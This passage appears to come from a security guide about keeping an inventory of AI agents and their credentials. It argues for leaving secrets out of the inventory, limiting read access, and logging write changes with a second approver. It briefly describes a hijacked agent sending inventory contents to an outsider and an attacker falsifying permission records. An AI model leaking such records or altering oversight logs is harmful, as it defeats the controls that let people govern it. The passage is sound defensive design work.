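A complete inventory would help an attacker choose a target, because it shows which agent can issue refunds, which credentials last longest, whose approval to fake and which actions go unlogged. It must therefore contain no passwords, keys or tokens, so that someone who steals it still has to break into something else. Dutta and Moharir designed their format this way, arguing that a record requiring raw credentials or confidential instructions would fail in practice. People who need to replace a key need only a reference to its entry in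 the secrets store.

Inventory records are sensitive even when they leave out secrets. Alice needs to see the records of her own agents, but only the security team needs to search all the records and follow every link. Agents should not be able to read the inventory unless their work requires it, because a hijacked agent could send its contents to an outsider.

Write access can be even more dangerous. If tools accept only keys listed in the registry, adding a key helps an intruder get in, and deleting one can stop a legitimate agent. An attacker who can edit both the declared and the actual permissions can also make them match. The department should require a second person to approve any change that widens access, and keep a log of those changes where the inventory's administrators cannot alter it.
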